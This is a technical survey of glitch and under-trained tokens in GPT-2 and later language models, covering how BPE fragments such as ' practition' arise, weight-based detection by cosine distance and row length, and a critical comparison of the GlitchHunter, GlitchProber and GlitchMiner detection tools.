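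*Glitch Token Catalog* found 9,468 instances of the longest one, token 35496, in 26 of OpenWebText's 20,610 files. All came from archive.org, where a few old comments contain huge blocks of these characters. One page has about 200,000 of them. Shorter runs occur on other sites, but the catalog found no other source for the long ones. *Glitch Token Catalog* infers that archive.org was probably the only reason the longer tokens exist, which is plausible if the tokenizer's sample included the same pages.

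### A fragment of "practitioner"

*SolidGoldMagikarp III* predicted that the origin of " practition" would remain a mystery. The token turned out to be a leftover fragment, which BPE creates while building a longer token and which rarely appears on its own afterwards.

The IDs show that BPE created " practition" first (17629), then " practitioners" (24068), and finally " practitioner" (32110). BPE must have formed the plural by merging " practition" with "ers", because the singular token didn't exist yet. It later formed the singular by merging " practition" with "er". The plural was probably more common in the sample, as it is in OpenWebText, where it appears in 14,646 files and the singular in 9,942.

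After those merges, the tokenizer rarely used " practition". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* found it only 13 times in OpenWebText. These instances included misspellings such as "practitioneer", rare forms such as "practitioning", and words split by line breaks, such as "practition-ers".

One of the misspellings, " practitionerr", seems to have an obvious split into " practitioner" and "r". GPT-2's tokenizer instead produces " practition" and "err", because earlier merges take precedence, as they did in "sheath":

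1. "e" and "r" join early to make "er", which leaves the final "r" on its own.
2. "er" and "r" join to make "err", which has ID 8056.
3. The earlier letters join to make " practition", which has ID 17629.
4. The merge for " practitioner", number 32110, needs " practition" followed by "er". The "er" is already part of "err", so the merge can't apply.

Not every leftover fragment behaves like a glitch token. The same post found that "ortunately", which occurs in 14 files, did, while " volunte", which occurs in 34, did not. Two examples are too few to establish a threshold, especially since each OpenWebText file bundles many web pages and may contain a token more than once.

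### Nested tokens and ID gaps

Some leftover fragments are nested inside longer ones. The token "oreAndOnline" has ID 40240, "InstoreAndOnline" has 40241 and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" has 40242. If the full string occurred N times in the tokenizer's sample and "oreAndOnline" appeared nowhere else, then "Inst" always came before "oreAndOnline". Once BPE had created "oreAndOnline", that pair also had a count of N and could be merged next. BPE then added "Buyable" in the same way, leaving the two shorter tokens with almost no use of their own.

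"oreAnd" came slightly earlier, at 40219, which suggests that it had some other uses. The search of OpenWebText found it in "IgnoreAndReturn", part of a function name in a tool for testing C code, in "RestoreAndExit", and in a song lyric with a missing space.

This reasoning also works as a general test. Let n(f) be the count of the pair that created a fragment f, and n(t) the count of the pair that later created a longer token t from it. BPE always chooses the most frequent pair, so these counts never rise from one merge to the next. The second merge uses up n(t) of the fragment's occurrences, and the number left over is

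r = n(f) − n(t)

If the two IDs are close together, particularly near the end of the list, n(f) and n(t) are usually almost equal, which means the fragment had few other uses in the tokenizer's sample. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* suggests using small gaps between IDs to find possible glitch tokens from the tokenizer, without access to the model or its training data.

The test is much less informative when the gap is large, as the following fragments show.

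| Fragment | ID | Files in OpenWebText | Longer token | ID | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " TheNitrome" | 42089 | 0 | " TheNitromeFan" | 42090 | 1 |
| "oreAnd" | 40219 | 3 | "oreAndOnline" | 40240 | 21 |
| "ertodd" | 36481 | 125 | " petertodd" | 37444 | 963 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 42202 | 0 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43453 | 1,251 |
| "EStream" | 39906 | 0 | "EStreamFrame" | 43177 | 3,271 |
| " practition" | 17629 | 13 | " practitioners" | 24068 | 6,439 |

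" practition" was often used outside " practitioners", as the gap of 6,439 suggests, but almost always in " practitioner", which later became a token too. When several longer tokens share a fragment, each can be much rarer than the fragment was, even if together they account for nearly all of its occurrences.

"EStream" is misleading for another reason. GPT-2 nearly always continues it as "EStreamControl", a name in a Python library for the game platform Steam. The fragment is therefore used outside "EStreamFrame", but apparently only in similar code. Gaps between token IDs reflect the text used to build the tokenizer, and text that was common there may be rare in the model's training data.

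The gap between "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" probably results from the leading space. When the username follows a slash, as in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", the tokenizer splits it into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The count for "GoldMagikarp" therefore included the username with and without a space before it, while the count for " SolidGoldMagikarp" included only the username with a space. Standard BPE counts pairs across the whole sample at every step, which conflicts with the proposal in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* that OpenAI's procedure processed more of this user's posts later on.

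### Missing text or absorbed fragments

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had left the sources of these tokens out of the training data, but *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* considers this unlikely for most glitch tokens. A glitch token could instead be a leftover fragment of a longer token. The text could then have been in the training data, but the model would never have seen the fragment because the tokenizer always used the longer token.

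The longest token in a family helps distinguish between these explanations because it cannot be absorbed into a longer one. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is such a token, so if it rarely appeared in GPT-2's training data, the username itself must have been rare there, at least after a space.

Land and Bartolo tested GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL for under-trained tokens. Their examples include "InstoreAndOnline", "embedreportprint", " externalToEVA", " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome", each of which is part of a longer token. This is what absorption would produce, although they chose the examples by hand. They did not confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-2. It may still have been rare in GPT-2's training data, since they tested only the 2% of tokens that looked least trained and used a strict criterion.

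They did confirm it in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, which also uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Other organizations trained both models on different text. Land and Bartolo found significantly more under-trained tokens in both than in GPT-2, which they think is probably because the two models' training data differed more from the data used to build the tokenizer. Text can therefore be missing from a model's training data even if nobody filtered it out.

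No file in OpenWebText contains " SolidGoldMagikarp" or " TheNitromeFan", and only one contains "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". If GPT-2's data was similar, absorption can't be the main explanation for these families, because the full strings were nearly absent too. The usernames' absence would make sense, since OpenAI built the training set from pages that Reddit users linked to, not from Reddit's comments.

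But a token with a count of zero in OpenWebText may still have been in GPT-2's training data. "assetsadobe" is one such token, yet GPT-2 follows it with a detailed and correct web address. "cffffcc" is also absent from OpenWebText, yet GPT-2 almost always adds "00", which completes the code for a shade of yellow, and then continues with program code. As with GPT-3's associations for " gmaxwell", these continuations must come from training text that contained the tokens. The creator of TPPStreamerBot also recalls that a website running GPT-2 once produced the bot's name and text in the format of its updates. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that some of the bot's posts were in the training data.

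Counts from OpenWebText can also overstate how often a token appeared in GPT-2's training data. The token ".[" is on the list of weird tokens even though it appears in 20,604 files. *Glitch Token Catalog* uses such cases to argue that rarity alone doesn't make a token glitch. It proposes that GPT-2 learns to ignore tokens that reveal little about the text after them, and then responds strangely when a prompt is about one of them. But the catalog reports that most instances of ".[" are in references from Wikipedia. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's data, so the token may have been far rarer there than the count suggests.

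Tokens that occur many times in very few places better support the catalog's argument. "UCHIJ" appears 880 times in OpenWebText, but in only five files and always within the string "UCHIJAAAA". A model trained on this data would learn what follows the token in a Minecraft crash log, but nothing about how to repeat it in a conversation. However, the catalog bases its account of how GPT-2 handles such tokens on sample outputs and does not measure what happens inside the model.

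The choice of data matters much less for " practition", which is rare because of ordinary English spelling. Almost any large collection of English web pages would show the same pattern. The token also exists in the later tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a peculiarity of GPT-2's data is unlikely to explain it.

There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI deliberately removed particular names. Greg Maxwell guessed that an early model had repeated abuse aimed at him and Peter Todd, and that OpenAI then filtered out text mentioning them. OpenWebText contains " petertodd" in 29 files, so such text was available on the web, but OpenAI may still have filtered it out. To test his guess, OpenAI would have to compare its data from before and after filtering.

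## Detecting under-trained tokens from a model's weights

GPT-2's published weights contain some information about how often each token appeared in training. Land and Bartolo used this information to detect under-trained tokens in three stages. Their program first sets aside tokens that it can't test with an ordinary prompt. It then ranks the rest by a number calculated from the embedding or unembedding matrix. Finally, it prompts the model with the lowest-ranked 2% to check whether the model can produce them. The ranking doesn't require the training data or running the model.

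### How training marks rare tokens

In the unembedding, each prediction pushes an absent token's row in the direction of −h, in proportion to the token's probability pᵢ. With a learning rate of η, and leaving aside the optimizer's other adjustments, the total movement over many predictions t is

Δuᵢ = −η Σₜ pᵢ(t) h(t)

The output vectors vary from one prediction to the next, but their average isn't zero. In the sum, the variations largely cancel while the average adds up. The rows of all absent tokens therefore drift in about the same direction, although they start from different random points. As the drift lowers a token's logits, its probability falls and the drift slows.

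Land and Bartolo also suggest viewing the result another way, in which a model can learn a constant vector that every output contains. Rows that point the opposite way then receive a strongly negative logit whatever the text is. In GPT-2, an obvious candidate for this constant is β, a learned vector that the last step before the unembedding adds to every output. This adds uᵢ · β to the logit of token i. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 this product is more negative for longer rows, many of which belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. This fits the suggestion, but it relates the product to row length, not directly to how often the token appeared in training.

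In a model with separate matrices, weight decay leaves a different trace in the unused rows of the input embedding. If each training step multiplies such a row, eᵢ, by (1 − ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay, its length after T steps is

‖eᵢ(T)‖ = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ ‖eᵢ(0)‖

With ηλ = 0.00003, for example, decay alone shrinks a row to about 5% of its original length over 100,000 steps. Decay also shrinks the rows of common tokens, but their gradient updates counteract it. A very short row therefore suggests that the token rarely appeared in the training data.

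This trace depends on how the developers applied weight decay, which they often don't document. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output vectors instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two model families from EleutherAI, decay affected only the weights used in a given training step. Their unused rows didn't approach zero but were still short enough to identify. OLMo v1.7 applies decay to its embeddings, and its untrained rows are close to zero.

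### The reference vector

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so every prediction updates every row of its single matrix, and a short row is no longer a safe sign of an unused token. For such models, Land and Bartolo look at the row's direction. They choose a reference set R of tokens that they know the model never or almost never saw, and average their rows:

u_ref = (1/|R|) Σᵢ uᵢ, with i running over the tokens in R

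They then calculate the cosine distance between this average and the row of each token in the vocabulary:

C(uᵢ, u_ref) = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. A low value means the token's row has drifted in a similar direction to the rows of the known unused tokens.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose R contains two tokens with the rows (−3, 1) and (−5, −1). Their average is (−4, 0), which has length 4. The table compares three other tokens with this average.

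| Token | Row | Length | Cosine | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2.4, 0.7) | 2.5 | 9.6 / (2.5 × 4) = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| B | (−3, 4) | 5 | 12 / (5 × 4) = 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | (3, 4) | 5 | −12 / (5 × 4) = −0.6 | 1.6 |

Token A is the most likely to be under-trained, and token C is the least likely. The length of a row doesn't affect its distance, so A's distance would still be 0.04 if its row were ten times shorter.

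The user has to choose the reference set by hand. Depending on the model, it can include reserved tokens that never occur in text, spare matrix rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, and tokens for unused bytes. Valid UTF-8 never contains the bytes 0xC0, 0xC1 or 0xF5 to 0xFF, and GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for each of these 13 because it includes all 256 bytes. With an unfamiliar family of tied models, the user may have to guess a set, see which tokens score lowest, and correct it. Mistakes matter most when the set is small, because one ordinary token can then pull the average toward the trained tokens.

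Land and Bartolo also tried two variants of the distance measure, because the rows in Google's Gemma models all pointed in similar directions. Before measuring distance, they either subtracted the average of all rows or removed the direction in which the rows varied most. Neither change consistently improved the results across seven models. In GPT-2 Medium, each variant led to 49 confirmed tokens, as did plain cosine distance and ordinary straight-line distance.

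For models with separate input and output embedding matrices, the program ranks tokens by the length of their input embedding rows. This needs no reference set and avoids the complication of the bias that GPT-J and Phi-2 add to each token's logit.

### Filtering and the prompt test

Before ranking, the program removes two kinds of token that it can't put into a prompt. A partial character is a token whose bytes make up only part of a UTF-8 character. The letter "é" takes the bytes 0xC3 and 0xA9, so a token for 0xC3 alone can't be typed as text. An unreachable token has readable text, but the tokenizer never produces the token from that text. To find unreachable tokens, the program converts each token to text, encodes the text again, and checks whether the original ID comes back. They usually result from configuration errors or manually added tokens.

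Because of this filter, the published counts of confirmed tokens leave out some that the model certainly never saw, such as the 13 unused bytes in GPT-2's vocabulary, even though these bytes serve well as reference tokens.

The program then tests the lowest-ranked 2% with three prompts:

- The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, and shows 19 completed trials with the candidate token as both input and output. The model has to complete one more.
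- The second shows an assistant explaining what a nonsense string means, in a reply that begins by quoting the string. It then asks about the candidate.
- The third announces a phrase that repeats forever, followed by a run of copies of the candidate.

These prompts work with models that can only continue text, and the model should give an ordinary token a high probability. For each prompt, the program generates three tokens at temperature 0 and records the highest probability the candidate received at any position. If the highest value across all three prompts is below 1%, the program counts the token as confirmed. Using several positions and quotation styles reduces the risk of confirming a token only because the model wrote a near copy, such as the same word without its leading space.

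The 1% limit is strict. A token that the model gives a probability of 5% after 19 demonstrations doesn't count as confirmed, even though the model will almost always write something else at that point. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass their test and still cause trouble in ordinary use.

The test can also make a well-trained token look under-trained. A marker that opens a document appears only in the model's input, so it may be well trained even though the model never produces it. In AI21's Jamba model, the weights show that such a marker was used in training, but the model gave it a probability of about 1 in 100 million. Some models are strongly biased toward one language and translate a token instead of repeating it. In these cases, the weights are more reliable than the prompts.

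### The check against OLMo's token counts

The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare their rankings with how often each token appeared in the first pass through OLMo v1.7's training text. All their indicators correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude, not only for the rarest tokens.

They also ran the prompt test on 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary, and confirmed 191 of them. When they tested only the lowest-ranked 2%, or 993 tokens, they confirmed 175, about 92% as many, while testing a fiftieth as many tokens. The confirmation rate was 17.6% among the low-ranked tokens and about 1 in 3,000 among the rest.

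A low rank only makes a token a candidate, since more than four in five of the low-ranked tokens in these figures reached a probability of at least 1% in one of the prompts. The 2% limit also suits some vocabularies better than others. In Gemma 2B, 3,161 of the 5,117 tested tokens were confirmed cases, which suggests that many more lay just beyond the limit.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this check for GPT-2, but OpenWebText is the nearest substitute for its training data. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* counted GPT-2's tokens in about 9 billion tokens of this text, and many of the 141 tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list never appeared. The study also measured the loose link between token IDs and frequency, finding a rank correlation of −0.725 (−1 would mean that counts always fall as IDs rise).

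### Models that share a tokenizer

Land and Bartolo applied the method to a wide range of models. Seven of them allow a comparison between tokenizers and training data.

| Model | Tokenizer | Training text | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | OpenAI's web pages | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | OpenAI's web pages | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | the Pile | 200 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Microsoft's data | 103 / 999 |
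| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | the Pile | 10 / 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | the Pile | 14 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | the Allen Institute's data | 178 / 993 |

EleutherAI trained both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX 20B on the Pile, a large public collection of text. GPT-J uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has 200 confirmed tokens. For GPT-NeoX 20B, EleutherAI fitted a new tokenizer to the Pile itself, and the model has only 10. OLMo then took over the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but learned from different text, and its count rose to 178. (The exact figure for OLMo varies between 175 and 179 with the choice of indicator.)

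Changing either the tokenizer or the training text while keeping the other fixed thus made a large difference. This strongly supports the view that under-trained tokens come mainly from a mismatch between the two. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer did almost as poorly on unfamiliar text as GPT-2's, so GPT-2's tokenizer isn't unusually bad in itself.

Training the tokenizer and the model on similar data doesn't prevent every under-trained token. The confirmed ones in GPT-NeoX 20B include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which look like leftover fragments of "AFFIRMED", " taxpayer" and " affidavit".

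Small differences between the counts mean much less. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL have the same tokenizer and training data, but their counts are 49 and 67. The two sizes of Gemma differ more, with 3,161 confirmed tokens in the 2B model and 800 in the 7B model. The prompts measure how well a model copies, which can vary between models with the same vocabulary. This variation could plausibly explain the gap between GPT-2 XL's 67 and Phi-2's 103, but it probably doesn't explain the much wider gap between GPT-J's 200 and GPT-NeoX's 10.

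The design of the prompts may explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The first prompt gives 19 examples that use the token itself, which makes copying much easier than in Rumbelow and Watkins's test, where the three examples used other words. GPT-2's tied embeddings may also make copying easier. GPT-2 can therefore fail their test and still assign the token a probability above 1% after the first prompt.

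The method also showed that every ASCII control character except the newline appears untrained in GPT-2, even the tab and the carriage return. Land and Bartolo suspect that OpenAI cleaned the training text but doesn't clean prompts the same way. If so, a user who pastes a program indented with tabs gives GPT-2 tokens it was never trained on. These 32 characters could make up a large share of the 49 confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-2 Medium.

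### Short and long rows in GPT-2

The published table doesn't include GPT-2 small. Quemy (2026) examined that model in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* and reports that Land and Bartolo's prompts confirmed 97 tokens in GPT-2. This would be the highest count for any version of GPT-2, but it may not be comparable with the others, because Quemy counts 36 confirmed tokens for Pythia-6.9B, while Land and Bartolo list 14 for what appears to be the same model. The two papers probably used different versions of the results or different counting rules.

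Quemy was studying something else, namely how to estimate the number of dimensions that an embedding matrix really occupies. Standard estimates rely on the distances between nearest neighbours, which hubness distorts when a matrix has a cluster of very short rows. This led to a direct comparison between short rows and under-trained tokens:

- In GPT-2, 50 of the 97 confirmed tokens are among the shortest 10% of rows. About 10 would be there by chance.
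- The tenth of the vocabulary that ranks lowest by cosine distance shares only 6% of its tokens with the shortest tenth, which is less than chance would give.
- The length of a row and the token's count in a sample of text have a correlation of −0.46, so the shortest rows mostly belong to frequent tokens.

Sorting GPT-2's vocabulary by row length would therefore put many common words at the top of the list and miss about half of the confirmed tokens. Some of the missed tokens probably have unusually long rows, which is consistent with the findings that many of GPT-2's longest rows belong to rare tokens and that weird tokens are among those farthest from the centroid in GPT-2 small. Land and Bartolo's choice to use direction instead of length for tied models makes a practical difference.

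In eight of the eleven models that Quemy examined closely, the matrix had a long tail of very short rows. The three models with tied embeddings had no such tail. Quemy hypothesizes that tying prevents it because every training step then updates every row, but didn't train models to test this.

Even with separate matrices, a short row may still have been trained. EleutherAI released Pythia's weights from before training, and Quemy compared them with the final weights for two small Pythia models. The shortest tenth of the rows had moved as far from their starting points as the others. Only the most extreme rows, such as spare rows that belong to no token, received no training, so the other short rows are better described as "less trained" than "untrained".

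*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses the same signal to estimate how often each of the 256 single-byte tokens appeared in the training data of three recent models, rather than to search a vocabulary for under-trained tokens. It uses spare rows at the end of the matrix as the reference, which avoids choosing tokens by hand. Qwen3.8, for example, has 248,320 rows but uses only 248,077. The study found that row length rises with frequency over part of the range, then falls for the most frequent tokens. An intermediate length can therefore belong to a moderately rare token or a very common one.

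### Comparing tokenizers through trained models

Developers normally judge a tokenizer by how much it compresses text. Some recent studies also train models with competing tokenizers and use the models' weights to see how many vocabulary entries are under-trained.

Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *MUTANT*, did this for a tokenizer designed for Indian languages. They trained two models of about one billion parameters with tied embeddings, each with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The first 180,000 tokens were the same in both. The remaining 20,000 were frequent phrases such as "in the morning" in one vocabulary and further tokens from ordinary BPE in the other. They added a few dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text, averaged their embedding rows, and found the K nearest tokens by cosine distance, with K between 10 and 400. Far fewer of these neighbours came from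 the last 20,000 entries in the vocabulary with phrases than in the other.

With dummy tokens as references, nobody has to guess which tokens went unused. The comparison finds the tokens closest to the unused ones, but it can't measure how many are under-trained, because there are always K nearest neighbours, even in a vocabulary without any under-trained tokens. Rana and colleagues therefore describe the neighbours as potential glitch tokens.

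Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, used both the weights and the prompts to study tokenizers for program code. In StarCoder2, an open code model, 44% of the lowest-ranked 2% of tokens were all or part of a variable or function name. One long token is placeholder Latin that begins "Loremipum", without the "s" of "ipsum". StarCoder2's developers published the tokenizer's training sample, so Land and Bartolo could trace this token and several of its fragments to a single document illustrating how long a Java variable name can be.

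Chizhov and colleagues then changed BPE so that one project could no longer create tokens by itself. In one version, the procedure skips any merge that occurs in fewer than a set number of code repositories. Another version chooses the pair with the highest value of

F · log R

where F is the number of times the pair occurs and R is the number of repositories that contain it. If a pair occurs in only one repository, log R is zero, and the pair drops to the bottom of the list however often it repeats. With Java code and a minimum of 20 repositories, the number of tokens that a separate test sample used at least once rose from 19,585 to 20,741, and compression improved slightly.

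The researchers also trained small models of 100 million parameters with these tokenizers and found substantially fewer under-trained tokens than with ordinary BPE. They reserved three unused tokens as references, reasoning that the embeddings of such tokens don't change in training. That can be true of input rows if there is no weight decay, but output rows do change, and their shared drift makes them useful as references.

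*Train It and Forget It* (2025) uses a simpler measure to study why a model performs differently when the same text is split into different tokens. It takes the smallest embedding length in each group of tokens as a sign of under-training, and finds smaller values in the groups it classes as sensitive than in the robust ones. This is consistent with under-trained tokens causing the difference, but the measure is crude because a single short embedding determines it, and in a model such as GPT-2 that embedding could belong to a common word.

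### Singular values of the output matrix

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a score that needs no reference tokens and no prompts. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the output matrix W as a product of three matrices:

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of the model's output vectors. S contains one number for each direction, its singular value, which is large if the rows of W extend far along that direction. U describes how strongly each token takes part in each direction. For token t, Miyashita's Weighted Projection Score adds up these contributions:

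WPS(t) = Σₖ Sₖ |Uₜₖ|

Tokens with low scores are candidates for glitch tokens. The proposed limit is two standard deviations below the average score of the vocabulary.

A short calculation shows what the score measures. Multiplying the decomposition by V gives WV = US, so Sₖ Uₜₖ is the component of the token's row wₜ along direction k. The score is therefore the sum of the absolute sizes of the row's components, while the row's length is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a row has components of 3 and 4, its length is 5 and its score is 7. With d dimensions, the two are always related by

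‖wₜ‖ ≤ WPS(t) ≤ √d ‖wₜ‖

The score is thus mostly another measure of length, and a sufficiently short row gets a low score whatever its direction. Miyashita didn't apply it to GPT-2, where it would probably work poorly because many of the shortest rows belong to common words and some glitch tokens have very long rows.

Miyashita reports candidates for three other models:

| Model | Candidates | Share of vocabulary | Typical low-scoring tokens |
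|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9,819 | 4.88% | reserved entries, Chinese gambling advertisements |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,543 | 2.17% | single ASCII characters, control characters |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,885 | 3.87% | Thai words, Arabic and Hebrew sequences, reserved entries |

In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the reserved entries have the lowest scores, as expected if training never used them. The candidates also include a Chinese string that users had already reported as a glitch token. This confirms that the score can find a known glitch token, but doesn't show how many others it misses. Miyashita points out that the low-scoring tokens in Gemma-2-2B look more like redundant entries than glitch tokens.

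Miyashita has not yet measured what share of the candidates are real glitch tokens or what share of real glitch tokens the score finds, and calls the limit of two standard deviations a rule of thumb. If the confirmation rate were the same as in OLMo, more than 8,000 of GPT-OSS-120B's 9,819 candidates would be tokens the model can repeat.

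## Detecting by behaviour, and repairing the damage

A ranking based on weights only produces candidates, and someone still has to run the model to see how it responds to them. Testing every token this way takes hours for a large vocabulary, so in 2024 researchers published three programs that need less testing. They mostly judged the programs by precision, the share of reported tokens that really are glitch tokens, and recall, the share of all glitch tokens that the program finds. Both figures depend on which test defines a glitch token, and each program came with a different test.

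### GlitchHunter and the clustering of embeddings

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first surveyed seven models, including text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The models' three tokenizers have 182,517 tokens in total. The models had to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. The survey classed a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks, and it found 7,895.

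In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, most of these tokens lay close together in embedding space. GlitchHunter uses this to avoid testing the whole vocabulary:

1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens.
2. Divide the resulting graph into clusters of strongly linked tokens.
3. Test about 5% of the tokens in each cluster, and keep the clusters where glitch tokens turn up.
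4. Build a new graph from the remaining tokens and repeat until no more tokens drop out.

Li and colleagues tried the program on eight open models. They report these results for GPT-2 small:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of the vocabulary | 0.54% | 38.79% |
| A random half, minus common English words | 2.79% | 30.23% |
| The k-means cluster nearest the centre | 21.54% | 41.03% |
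| GlitchHunter | 100% | 58.91% |

Across all eight models, GlitchHunter's precision averaged 99.44% and its recall 63.20%. On GPT-2 XL it took 74 minutes, compared with 372 for a full test.

The GPT-2 figures are doubtful, however. They imply that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL each have exactly 349 glitch tokens, a total that also fits the survey's percentages for text-davinci-003, which has the same vocabulary. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from the survey, which didn't include GPT-2, so they probably scored GPT-2 against GPT-3's failures. GPT-2 small must have far more failures than that, since it couldn't copy 18 of 100 ordinary words in Rumbelow and Watkins's test. The first baseline's recall of 39% is also odd, because a random half of the vocabulary should contain about half of the glitch tokens.

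### GlitchProber and activity inside the model

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a model between input and output. Their only test for a token was whether the model could repeat it when asked, at temperature 0. In Llama-2-7b-chat, 6,425 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary failed.

They then compared these tokens with ordinary ones inside the model. They recorded the attention patterns, which show how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token, and the activity in the MLP layers. The values were similar across ordinary tokens but much more scattered across glitch tokens. The difference was largest in the later layers, 19 to 31.

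GlitchProber uses this difference to detect anomalous tokens. It tests a random 10% of the vocabulary with the repetition prompt and records the model's activity in selected layers for each one. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, compresses the recordings to 75 numbers per token. GlitchProber then trains a classifier on these numbers to separate the tokens that failed from those that passed. Classifying each remaining token takes only one pass through the model, whereas a full test generates about 20 tokens of text. GlitchProber then gives the repetition test to every token the classifier flags.

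This last step guarantees 100% precision, because the same test both confirms and defines a glitch token. Recall is therefore more informative. Across five models, it averaged 64.47% for GlitchProber and 26.52% for GlitchHunter. GlitchProber's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.78 in this comparison. The abstract gives 0.86, which matches a separate experiment in the same paper. Without the final test, the score fell to between 0.42 and 0.61, so the classifier alone makes many mistakes.

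GlitchProber saves the most time with large vocabularies. It took 62 minutes on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 74 for GlitchHunter. On Qwen-7B-Chat, whose vocabulary is almost five times as large, it took 93 minutes and GlitchHunter took 721.

### GlitchMiner and uncertain predictions

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, search for tokens that leave the model unsure how to continue. They measure this uncertainty as entropy. If a prompt asks the model to repeat token t, and the model gives each possible next token v the probability P(v), the entropy is

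H(t) = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

Suppose only four tokens are possible. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.17 if the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, and about 1.39 if it gives each 25%.

Calculating the entropy of every token would require running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner instead starts from one token, t₀, and uses the gradient of the entropy to estimate the values for its neighbours:

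Ĥ(t) = H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (eₜ − eₜ₀)

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t. The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the program considers just the 32 nearest neighbours. It runs the model on the eight with the highest estimates, checks whether they are glitch tokens, and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

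Wu and colleagues count how many glitch tokens each method finds among its first 1,000 or 2,000 candidates, but do not report precision and recall directly. The table shows the results for 2,000 candidates. Its third column covers the first stage of Land and Bartolo's method, which ranks tokens using the model's weights.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Ranking from weights | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
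| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 93 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's average corresponds to a precision of 49%. Its recall is unknown because the total number of glitch tokens in each model is not given. Wu and colleagues left out GlitchProber because it needs labelled examples, which they thought made it too different for a fair comparison. GlitchHunter did much worse than in its own paper, perhaps partly because it produces an unranked set of tokens.

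Ranking tokens by the model's weights did almost as well as GlitchMiner on most of these models, and it needs no gradients. Entropy can also miss tokens that a model confidently gets wrong. One may be " Dragonbound", since GPT-3 consistently answered "Deity" when asked to repeat it.

### A common word that failed the test

One of the glitch tokens that Li and colleagues found in text-davinci-003 is "Assuming". When they asked the model to repeat it, the model answered "You are asking me to repeat the string". The model seems to have misunderstood the request. English sentences often begin with "Assuming", so the model must have seen this token many times in training, though no count is available. It is therefore a glitch token by their definition but almost certainly not an under-trained one.

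There is evidence that this applies to more than one word. Li and colleagues also counted how often their glitch tokens occur in Alpaca-52k, a public collection of instructions and answers. The glitch tokens from text-davinci-003 made up 1.26% of the text, though they are only about 0.7% of the vocabulary. Rare tokens couldn't make up that much ordinary text. A few common tokens may account for most of it, but tokens that common can't be under-trained.

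The opposite disagreement also occurs, because a model can sometimes repeat a token it rarely saw in training, especially if the prompt contains several copies of it.

This makes comparisons between methods difficult. The three papers all tested Llama-2-7b-chat, with very different totals:

| Paper | A token counts if the model | Glitch tokens in Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | fails at least one of three tasks | about 2,300 (implied by its recall) |
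| GlitchProber | fails one repetition prompt | 6,425 |
| GlitchMiner | fails all three repetition prompts | 532 found among 2,000 candidates |

GlitchHunter's recall on this model was 65% in its own paper but 30% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, even though it found more glitch tokens there (1,955 instead of about 1,494). Its recall fell because the total number of tokens counted as glitch tokens had almost tripled. The wording of the prompts must matter a great deal, since a single repetition task produced a much higher total than three tasks combined. A method that correctly identifies under-trained tokens can also have low recall because the test counts words like "Assuming" as glitch tokens.

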